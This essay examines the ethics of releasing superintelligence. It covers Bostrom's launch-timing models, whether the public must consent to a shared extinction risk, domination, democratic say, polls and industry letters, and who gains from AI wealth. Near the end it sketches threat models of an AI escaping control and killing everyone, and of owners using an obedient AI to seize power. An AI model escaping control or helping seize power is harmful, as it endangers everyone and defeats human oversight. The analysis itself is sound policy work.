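This question came up again in 2026, when a reader of Bostrom's paper challenged him on LessWrong. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe in his models could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The reader used this to compare two deals. In Deal 1, a launch kills everyone with probability R and otherwise gives everyone a vastly longer life. In Deal 2, the launch is certain to kill a fraction R of humanity, and the survivors get the longer life. If the victims in Deal 2 are chosen at random,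 each person has the same chances of dying and of getting the longer life under both deals, so a model based only on each person's prospects gives the two deals the same value.

R can be large in Bostrom's simpler models. The reader rebuilt one of them and found that, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. Launching then would give people an overall life expectancy of 774 years. In Deal 2, 32% would mean killing about 2.6 billion of the eight billion people now alive.

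The reader argued that Deal 2 is plainly horrible because it kills a large part of humanity so that the rest can prosper. On this view, Deal 1 is no better, because Deal 2 at least leaves survivors who can carry on, which matters to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. Deal 1 must then also be horrible, and calculating the best time to accept it is like calculating the best time to commit an atrocity. The reader was also willing to adjust Deal 2 to meet objections, for example by having the lottery pick whole families so that it wouldn't split them up.

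In reply, Bostrom gave two reasons why someone might treat the deals differently. First, a random draw would equalize people's chances but make their outcomes radically unequal, and some egalitarians care about outcomes, especially when the inequality has nothing to do with people's efforts or choices. Second, killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. The reader admitted neglecting the point about unequal outcomes but didn't think it undermined the argument.

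Bostrom's point about outcomes identifies a real difference. With R at 32%, Deal 2 would leave about 5.4 billion people who owed their long lives to the deaths of the others, while Deal 1 would leave none. The deals would also feel very different to a family of five. In Deal 1, they have a 68% chance of all surviving and a 32% chance of all dying. In Deal 2, with a separate draw for each person, the chance that all five survive is only about 15%, and there is about an 85% chance that some die and leave the others to mourn them. Drawing whole families together would remove this difference, but the survivors would still have profited from the deaths of strangers.

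Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing for AI companies. Steigleder quotes the philosopher Alan Gewirth's claim that innocent people have an absolute right not to be the intended victims of a killing. Deal 2, as the reader describes it, would violate that right. Deal 1 wouldn't, because nobody intends the catastrophe. But a company that builds and launches a superintelligence does more than allow technology to progress, a description that better fits a government that decides not to ban it. The company would be risking other people's lives, which is usually less bad than killing them on purpose but can still be a serious crime if the risk is high enough.

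The reader's argument is weak if R is very small. If R is one in a million, Deal 2 would mean picking 8,000 people and killing them, which most people would still find monstrous. Deal 1 would mean a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in return for far longer lives for everyone, and many people would probably accept it. At this level of risk, Deal 2 is horrifying mainly because it involves deliberate killing, which Deal 1 does not.

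Suppose that nobody kills anyone on purpose, and that Deal 2 is a medicine that everyone takes and that kills a random fraction R of them. The medicine would be very safe if R were one in a million, but at 32% hardly any doctor would give it to a healthy woman of 40 without asking her, however long it would let her live if she survived. Here the size of the risk alone makes the deal look wrong, and Deal 1 exposes her to a risk of the same size. This is a good objection to the high risks that are sometimes worth taking under Bostrom's simpler models, even though the two deals are not morally equivalent.

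Waiting for a safer launch also harms some people. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's model is eight months away. Waiting 11 years would shorten people's life expectancy by a tenth on average and reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. But at the model's death rate, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years, before they could benefit. If the launch then succeeded, the survivors would owe part of their safety to a delay that had taken away other people's only chance of a longer life.

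## Does a shared gamble need the consent of those who share it?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on everyone alive. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably add decades to her life. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions that would save them, and doctors have to respect this. Nobody has asked everyone alive to consent to the launch, so Bostrom's comparison invites an objection even if the launch is a good bet for each person and the developers would die too if it failed.

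One reader made this objection on LessWrong, writing that the analysis left out the patient's preferences and assumed that a utilitarian planner would decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to help her choose. Similarly, a researcher can study the consequences of different launch dates without taking a view on who ought to choose between them. He added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way different groups might want to push that decision.

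That is a fair defence of the paper. A doctor who tells a heart patient that surgery would raise her life expectancy hasn't forced her to have it, and Bostrom lists her tolerance for risk among the things that should affect her choice. But if the calculation is only advice to a patient who then decides, a favourable result doesn't entitle an AI company to go ahead without asking the people who would share the risk.

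Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver waiting at a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He asks them even though he would die in the crash too. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people.

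The example is a little unfair to AI developers, because five minutes is a trivial gain and any sensible family would refuse. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. The jump might now be worth the risk, but the driver has more reason to ask his passengers, since he can no longer guess what they would say.

### What would count as consent

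In medicine, a patient consents if she understands the risks, agrees to the treatment and could have refused. To meet that standard before releasing an AI system, a company would have to explain the danger to everyone in the world and hold the system back if anyone refused. People couldn't opt out individually, because a worldwide catastrophe would also kill those who had never used the system. Even if each person had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would refuse. Young children couldn't answer, so somebody would have to answer for them.

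A developer might claim instead that people would agree if they understood the choice. Surgeons can rely on such hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious crash victim because nobody can ask her in time and almost anyone in her position would agree. But the nurse can be asked about the AI gamble, and it is far from obvious what she would say. To support the claim, a developer would need evidence about what informed people choose, perhaps from randomly selected groups in many countries who spent several days hearing both sides.

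Without such evidence, a developer could attribute almost any preference to the public. Häggström expects some of Bostrom's defenders to say that people are confused and that their true preferences match Bostrom's calculation. He regards this argument as a kind of paternalism. People's behaviour is also hard to interpret. When LessWrong commenters argued about whether ordinary people care much about humanity's survival, one pointed to falling birth rates and another to plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

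The remaining possibility is that institutions authorise the risk on people's behalf. An agency certifies each new model of airliner without asking every passenger, and voters can replace the legislature that set up the agency. To authorise an AI release in this way, a body would need the legal power to refuse it, enough independent information to know when to refuse, and some accountability to the people at risk. A law that only made the company publish its safety tests would not be enough, because the company would still decide whether to release the AI.

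Any of these kinds of consent also has to cover the gamble actually being taken. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new system had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. Someone who accepts a 2% risk from AI development as a whole hasn't agreed to this cumulative risk.

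### Living at somebody else's discretion

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to join the "beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that the family had a real grievance even though the boy was unhurt.

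They explain the grievance as a case of domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. On the account they adopt, anyone who can interfere in another person's choices at will and with impunity dominates that person. In Arizona, the car companies had this kind of power over the residents' safety. The companies had moved there from states with stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the people who lived near the tests.

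How easily a person can get away partly determines how much she depends on someone else's decisions. A swimming coach exposes a learner to some danger, but the learner can find another coach. The family in Chandler could have moved, though at considerable cost, but the fisherman has nowhere to go.

Developers' own exposure to the risk does little to answer this complaint. A drunk driver may die in the crash he causes, and fear of dying may slow him down a little, but the safety of the people around him still depends on his choices. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that even two drunk drivers who endanger each other equally dominate each other. The directors of an AI company could share every danger with the nurse and still have power over her life that she doesn't have over theirs.

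Maheshwari and Nyholm think the complaint also remains when the bet is favourable. The family might eventually benefit from self-driving cars and still object to how the companies treated them. Hansson would allow a risk if it belongs to an equitable system that works to the exposed person's advantage, and Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not involve domination. They also doubt that money is enough, because someone who is compensated can remain as dependent as before. By this reasoning, apocalypse insurance would not resolve the complaint if people had to take the payment and the risk together.

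The account seems to condemn too much. For example, a man who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that domination counts against such activities but that their benefits can outweigh it. They think the benefits in Chandler do not outweigh it.

This concession matters more for AI than for frisbees, because if a pleasant afternoon can outweigh a little domination, several more centuries of life for everyone might outweigh a lot of it. Maheshwari and Nyholm rely on judgements about particular cases and don't offer a rule for weighing benefits against domination. Their argument is more persuasive as a comparison between ways of making the same decision. Two companies might release identical systems at the same level of risk, one after an accountable regulator had approved the release and the other after its board alone had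 decided to. The second company dominates people more, and the benefits can't excuse this, because people would have received the same benefits from the first.

### Who should have a say

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) considers this all-affected principle as a way of deciding who belongs to a democracy. A group can't settle that by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote.

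Goodin argues that giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision would mean giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Who is affected depends on how the vote goes. Allowing an AI release would expose everyone to the danger, while forbidding it would deny patients the medicine it might have produced. The only way to identify the voters beforehand is therefore to include everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome.

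*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries between democracies, which is what people wanted it for. The objection is strong for most decisions, since it would be absurd to give the fisherman a vote on parking in Lisbon. But the objection is much weaker for a technology that could kill everyone, because the group at risk has no boundary.

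People who say that the whole world shares both the gains and the danger of AI have conceded that the whole world is affected, which makes the principle harder to resist. They can still argue that developers will choose well, but they can't deny that the public has a legitimate interest in the choice.

Supporters of the principle also disagree about how much say each person should have. As the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö describes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, some want everyone to have an equal chance of taking part, while others want each person's influence to match what that person has at stake. Even the second version could give insiders little influence, because everyone else's combined stakes could be far larger. In the earlier example, an average person could gain $10,000 or lose $1 million, and each of 1,000 insiders could gain $1 billion or lose $100 million. If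 each person's votes were proportional to their possible gain plus their possible loss, the insiders would have only about 0.014% of the votes.

### Vetoes, delays and governments

One reply is that requiring everyone's consent would stop all technology. Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. He also thinks that anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because people couldn't opt out.

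Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of paralysis. Making toast creates a minute risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, so an absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid it. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Sune Holm examines two solutions. The right could apply only above some threshold of risk, or people could be free to infringe it as long as they owed compensation. He finds practical problems with both, and concludes that the difficulty seems to defeat the right unless somebody can say where the threshold lies. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for a solution in the idea of risk, by separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A fatal toaster fire would be abnormal. An AI catastrophe is harder to dismiss as abnormal if the developer's own engineers expect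 their safety methods to fail on more capable systems.

Steigleder offers a distinction that fits AI better. A general ban on some risks would take away too much of people's freedom, while general permission for others would do too much damage to their well-being. Making toast and ordinary driving are risks of the first kind, which people must be allowed to impose. Releasing a frontier model seems to be of the second kind, because very few companies can do it, and requiring them to get permission would leave almost everyone's daily life unchanged.

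The reply that requiring consent would cause paralysis succeeds against giving everyone a veto, but not against a majority vote or a regulator. With a veto, one person who refused could keep a cure from eight billion people, which would give him the same kind of unchecked power over them that Maheshwari and Nyholm object to. Häggström agrees that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

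A second reply is that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. *Risks and impositions* quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who writes that people who would benefit from a risky project may have good reason to object to stricter safety requirements. A woman with terminal cancer could say that nobody asked her whether the cure should wait for a referendum. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people would die during a six-month campaign.

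Those deaths would result from the vote only if, without it, the release would have gone ahead six months earlier, succeeded and delivered its cures almost at once. A government could avoid much of the delay by consulting people while the company was still building the system, or during the pause before wide use that Bostrom often favours. Even so, the woman's complaint is serious. When a surgeon waits for a patient's signature, the delay can harm only that patient. With AI, she and the people who are more cautious must either all wait or all take the gamble. That is a good reason to have a common procedure for deciding, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide for both.

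The most practical reply is that elected governments can speak for their citizens. If Congress created an agency that could refuse AI releases, an American who disliked one of its decisions couldn't say that the company had imposed the risk on its own. But Häggström thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was the central issue and voters were well informed about it. Hardly any existing law meets that standard, and aviation rules have authority even if the last election was about taxes. Still, many countries require a referendum or a large majority to change their constitutions, and a gamble with everyone's life seems at least as important.

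Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk. The nurse in Lisbon can vote for the European Parliament, which helps make the rules for AI systems sold in Europe, though a system never sold there could still cause a catastrophe. The fisherman can vote only in Ghana. Some theorists would say he has no claim to more, because only people subject to a government's laws should vote on them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, read this all-subjected principle as sympathetically as they can but still find serious difficulties with it. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. If they are right, Congress can accept a risk on behalf of Americans but not the fisherman.

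Ghana's government could accept the gamble on a citizen's behalf by joining a treaty, but would have little bargaining power. Even Denmark, an American ally, couldn't enforce its nuclear-free policy in Greenland.

### The same stakes and different answers

People can disagree about a release even if they all stand to gain and lose the same things. Suppose a successful release would give each person 20 more years of life and a catastrophe would take away 40. By the earlier calculation, someone who values all these years equally should accept a risk of up to about 33%. A more cautious person, who minds losing a year four times as much as she would enjoy gaining one, should accept only 20/(20 + 160), or about 11%. If both think the risk is 15%, the first person will want the release and the second won't, though neither has made a mistake.

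They might also disagree because he thinks the risk is 5% and she thinks it is 40%. Better evidence could bring their estimates together, but it wouldn't determine how cautious they should be.

Suppose the other three are even more cautious, so that the highest risks the five would accept are 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 11% and 33%. The risk they accept as a group then depends on how they decide.

| Who has to agree | The release goes ahead if the risk is below |
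|---|---|
| All five | 0.1% |
| Any three | 2% |
| Any one | 33% |

AI development is closest to the last row. If each of the five ran a company that could release the system alone, the least cautious of them would decide for everyone, even though their stakes were identical and none was greedier than the rest. So even if exactly the same people gain and bear the risks, companies run by ordinary, decent directors could still release systems that most people would reject.

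Each of these limits implies a judgment about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. Someone who accepts a risk of up to 33% considers one missed danger as bad as two false alarms, while someone whose limit is 2% considers it as bad as 49. Engineers can use tests to estimate how often a system will fail, but not to determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. Whoever writes a company's release policy has to choose that number, even if the policy never mentions it.

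### What the public and the developers have asked for

Polls give some idea of what Americans would choose. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 US adults what the government should put first. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults that September and October. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Five percent supported fast, unregulated development.

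These questions didn't describe the whole gamble. Gallup's wording combined safety with data security, so someone who worried only about her bank details would have given the same answer as someone who feared extinction. Respondents might also have answered differently if the question had mentioned a possible benefit, such as a cure for ageing. But people who expect to benefit from AI also seem to prefer caution. In the 2024 interviews for the Pew survey, experts were far more likely than the public to expect a personal benefit, yet similar majorities of experts (56%) and the public (58%) worried more about government regulation not going far enough than about it going too far.

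Answering a poll falls well short of giving consent, and nobody polled the fisherman. But the poll results are evidence against a developer's claim that people would agree to rapid development if asked.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anyone could sign, but the organisers wrote the text and the signatories chose themselves, so the statement doesn't represent the public. Under its terms, even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would have to wait if the public didn't want it. The statement leaves open how much support would be enough and whether people in every country would count.

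Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on July 28, 2026, was an AI insider. It launched with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

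The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown, but says that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Such tools could eventually give outsiders a real choice, since a government can't slow AI down without the means to do so. But the people who proposed them work for the companies concerned, and they asked only one national government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains part of their motive, which is that no company thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

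In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on all frontier laboratories to agree at once on a common framework for pacing their work. Because voters elected them, these lawmakers have a better claim to speak for outsiders than the employees do in their letter. But the companies would still agree on the framework among themselves.

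On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Americans had a say only through their elected president, and people in other countries had none. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that keeps its promises is like the kind master, who behaves well but could stop.

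## Unequal wealth: who gets more of the gain and who can avoid the harm

For the companies that signed the White House accord, the owners' gains are easier to measure than the directors' or anyone else's. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Divided equally among everyone on earth, that would be about $190 each. Actual ownership is very unequal, and so is people's ability to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

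### Who owns the companies

At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Together, the stakes were worth roughly $260 billion more than the two companies had invested. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the offer price, each co-founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, roughly a hundred million times an equal share.

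Most people can't buy shares in OpenAI because it is still a private company. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* puts its value at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI's for-profit arm in October 2025, a stake then valued at $135 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have millions of shareholders, so these gains reach beyond the direct owners. If the nurse's pension fund holds Amazon shares, she indirectly owns a tiny part of Anthropic and is, to that small extent, an insider. But share ownership is concentrated. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of household-held shares, while the poorer half own about 1%.

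A large stake doesn't always give its owner a say in what the company releases. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the co-founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that a separate trust can appoint and remove most of the board. Like the nurse, Amazon therefore gains from a successful release without deciding on it, though its gain is billions of times larger.

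### Owners, users and workers

The same release might add $200 to the nurse's pension and save her time that she values at $1,000 a year. If the hospital then needs fewer nurses and her pay falls by $3,000, she is worse off, despite gaining as both an owner and a user. Estimates of the value users get from AI leave out such losses.

Those losses could be very large if AI can do most jobs. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that wages have always been more evenly distributed than income from property. An AI that replaced workers would move income from them to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital.

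Suppose 100 people produce 100 baskets of goods a year. Everyone shares 60 baskets equally as wages, and the ten people who own all the capital divide the other 40. AI then doubles production to 200 baskets, but wages fall to a fifth of the total.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 people without capital | 0.6 baskets | 0.4 baskets |
| Each of the 10 owners | 4.6 baskets | 16.4 baskets |

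Ninety people lose a third of their income while the economy doubles. They would have gained if wages had stayed above 30% of production, so the result depends on how completely AI replaces workers and on whether the owners pay taxes that support everyone else.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say that superintelligence makes extreme concentration of wealth more likely, though they don't claim that such concentration is likely. They say the same of a reshuffling of wealth, in which some people who are rich today would lose their position because they owned the wrong companies or had the wrong skills.

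### Why wealth can make people more careful

A rich person who could become much richer has a reason to take risks, but also has a comfortable life to lose. Jones's 2024 thought experiment about AI and growth is based on a model of this trade-off. An earlier version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), describes a society choosing how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by about 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the society survives, it keeps the higher consumption permanently.

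Let c be a person's yearly consumption and v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of that consumption. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, another year of AI adds g to consumption and costs δ × v(c) in expected loss of life. Society should therefore keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ.

With these figures, g/δ is 10. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) starts at about 6. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, which raises v(c). Society should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

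How soon society should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before society should stop, which takes 40 years and brings a total risk of 33%. For comparison, income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

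The answer also depends on how dangerous the AI is. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5. The value of life in the United States is already higher than that, so Americans shouldn't run the AI even for a year.

Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. In his formula, with γ at 2, a person's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is their consumption as a multiple of the American average, and death counts as 0. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year has a welfare of 5, and doubling their consumption would raise it to 6. The gamble is worthwhile for them if the chance of death is below 1 − 5/6, or about 17%.

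| Consumption now | Highest risk worth taking to double it | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a year | 17% | 29% |
| $40,000 a year | 8% | 14% |
| $400,000 a year | 0.7% | 1.4% |

By this calculation, a director who already lives on $400,000 a year should refuse a 2% risk of death even for unlimited wealth. That is far below the 91% risk that was acceptable for the insider when the billion dollars was counted at face value. If directors accept higher risks for themselves, they may want something other than consumption, such as glory or power, or extra money may lose its value to them more slowly than Jones assumes.

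The formula doesn't work for very poor people. Below about $5,700 a year, it implies that life is worse than death, which is false of the many people who live on less. We can therefore use it to compare a cleaner and a director in the United States, but not to draw conclusions about the fisherman in Ghana.

The result changes if AI lengthens lives. In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the death rate may also fall by half.

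| How quickly money loses its value | Fast growth | Fast growth and half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. If the death rate is also halved, the combined gain justifies a risk of more than one in four.

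The prospect of longer lives also narrows the gap between the risks that rich and poor people would accept. Someone who values all years of life equally should accept up to a 50% risk of death to double the years they have left, whether they live on $20,000 a year or $400,000. If everyone got the life-extending medicine, the director and the cleaner could accept similar risks. If only the director could afford it, he would still accept a risk of up to 50%, but the cleaner would accept only as much risk as her own smaller gains justified.

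### People whose lives are going badly

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people should, because they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

Suppose two people each have 40 years left, but one has a comfortable life and the other's life is half as good. The first would lose the equivalent of 40 comfortable years by dying now, and the second would lose 20. If a successful launch would give each of them 60 comfortable years, the first should accept a risk of death of up to 33% and the second up to 67%.

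Bostrom adds that many people think society should give extra weight to the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. He thinks this view supports launching sooner, because the worst off have the most to gain from an early launch.

The argument depends on poor people getting the benefits. Suppose the comfortable person still gets 60 comfortable years, but the struggling person gets no extra years and a life only a tenth better. A successful launch then gives the struggling person the equivalent of 22 comfortable years, compared with 20 without it.

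| Highest risk worth taking | Both get the full benefit | The struggling person gets little |
|---|---|---|
| For the comfortable person | 33% | 33% |
| For the struggling person | 67% | 9% |
| For both together, counted equally | 50% | 27% |
| For both together, with the struggling person counted double | 56% | 23% |

Giving extra weight to the worst off supports taking more risk if they share fully in the gains, and less if they don't. Bostrom's claim about poor people therefore depends on who gets the profits, a question he leaves aside.

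Outsiders can also easily underestimate how much people value a hard life. Bostrom himself cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Someone with that preference values a year of their present life at least 11/12 as much as a healthy one. If the struggling person felt the same way, their limit in the first case would be 39% or lower, close to the comfortable person's 33%. The patients were ill rather than poor, so the study is only indirect evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that people with difficult lives would readily risk them.

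### An epidemic that money can partly avoid

Wealth can buy distance from the danger, better treatment, or time to wait for a cure in a partial catastrophe, but it protects nobody in a common-fate one. The clearest example of a partial catastrophe is probably an epidemic caused by a virus that someone designed with an AI system's help. A director could work from a country house for a year and have groceries delivered, while a delivery driver would have to keep meeting people.

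COVID-19 killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, according to Jones, and the danger followed this pattern. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics counted about 66 deaths involving the disease for every 100,000 working-age men in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and security work, between March and December 2020, compared with about 31 for all working-age men. The office warned that these figures don't prove that the jobs caused the difference. Men in low-paid work were also more likely to live in crowded homes and to be in poor health already, but money can reduce those disadvantages too.

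Wealth and power didn't prevent infection with COVID-19. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, needed intensive care, and Donald Trump, then the US president, was also hospitalized. But Trump received an experimental antibody treatment that almost nobody else could get.

In a worse epidemic, the gap could be larger. Suppose the driver has a 60% chance of catching the virus and a 3% chance of dying if he does, so his overall chance of death is 1.8%. The director has a 10% chance of catching it and, with better care, a 1.5% chance of dying if he does, so his overall chance of death is 0.15%, one-twelfth of the driver's.

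This affects how much risk the driver and the director would accept from an AI release. Suppose each would gain $1,000 from it and values their own life at $10 million. The epidemic would cost the driver $180,000 in expected loss of life and the director $15,000. The driver should then accept the release only if its chance of causing an epidemic is below about 0.6%, while the director should accept a chance of up to about 7%.

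But Jones's model suggests that rich people pay more to protect their lives. If the director valued his life at $120 million, his expected loss would also be $180,000, and he would be as cautious as the driver because the two effects of wealth would cancel out. They are unlikely to cancel exactly in practice, particularly because the director would also gain far more than $1,000.

Some people who run AI companies have made private preparations for disaster. Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and land in California that he could fly to. *Wired* reported in 2023 that plans for Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii included an underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies, though Zuckerberg has played down the shelter, comparing it to a basement.

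A shelter could help its owner survive an epidemic or a few months without electricity. It would be much less useful against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, and Altman said in 2023 that such preparations wouldn't help if advanced AI went wrong. These reports show that a few insiders have protection most outsiders lack, but not that this protection has made anyone more willing to release a dangerous system.

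### When insiders gain from the harm

In an epidemic, the director is safer than the driver but would still prefer that the epidemic didn't happen. A seizure of power is different, because the people who carried it out would benefit from what they did to everyone else.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe two ways AI could concentrate power. The first organization to build superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from doing what it wanted. Automated police and surveillance could also let a government stay in power without much support. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If machines did all three jobs, a ruler could ignore these people and keep more of what the country produced.

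Some safety research might protect the owners of AI while increasing the danger to everyone else. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, and a 5% chance of helping its owners seize power. Engineers then make it reliably obedient, which lowers the chance of escape to 2% but raises the chance of a seizure to 15%, because the owners can now trust the system to help them. The danger to the public rises from 15% to 17%, while the danger to the owners falls from 10% to 2%. The owners' fear of dying would lead them to fund the research, but it would give them no reason to prevent a seizure of power.

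Most insiders would have little to gain if one company's leaders seized power. That would threaten the company's rivals, most of its staff and probably its shareholders. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also think that typical people care much more about controlling their own lives than about controlling other people's, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. But a seizure of power would require only a few unusual people in the right positions.

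This makes the control of AI companies important even when their owners are sensible. Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust that is supposed to have five independent members, so no one can decide alone. Nothing about this arrangement suggests that the founders want power over a country, but outsiders don't choose the founders or the trust's members and would have to rely on them to refuse such power.

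### Proposals to share the gains

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that people who share the risk of AI should also share the benefits. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the danger from superintelligence, so they think fairness requires that she get a matching share of the gains if it turns out well. Under their broader Risk Compensation Principle, public policy should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when they could not be compensated after the harm, for example because they would be dead.

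They also warn that charging developers for the risk without rewarding them for benefits to other people could create worse incentives than doing neither, since it might stop projects that would leave nearly everyone better off.

Supporting everyone should take a smaller share of world output as the world gets richer. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size in 2017. At Jones's growth rate of 10% a year, that would take about 40 years. With that much wealth, even slightly generous owners could end poverty, so the important thing would be that they gave something.

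Companies and countries also have a selfish reason to agree early on sharing the gains from superintelligence. Nobody yet knows which of them will gain most, and a second fortune is worth less to most people than the first. A developer that might lose the race could sensibly promise to share its winnings if its rivals promised the same, as insurance against losing.

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, turns this idea into a contract. A company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. If the clause took a fifth of any yearly profit above $1 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe $200 billion, or about $25 for each person on earth.

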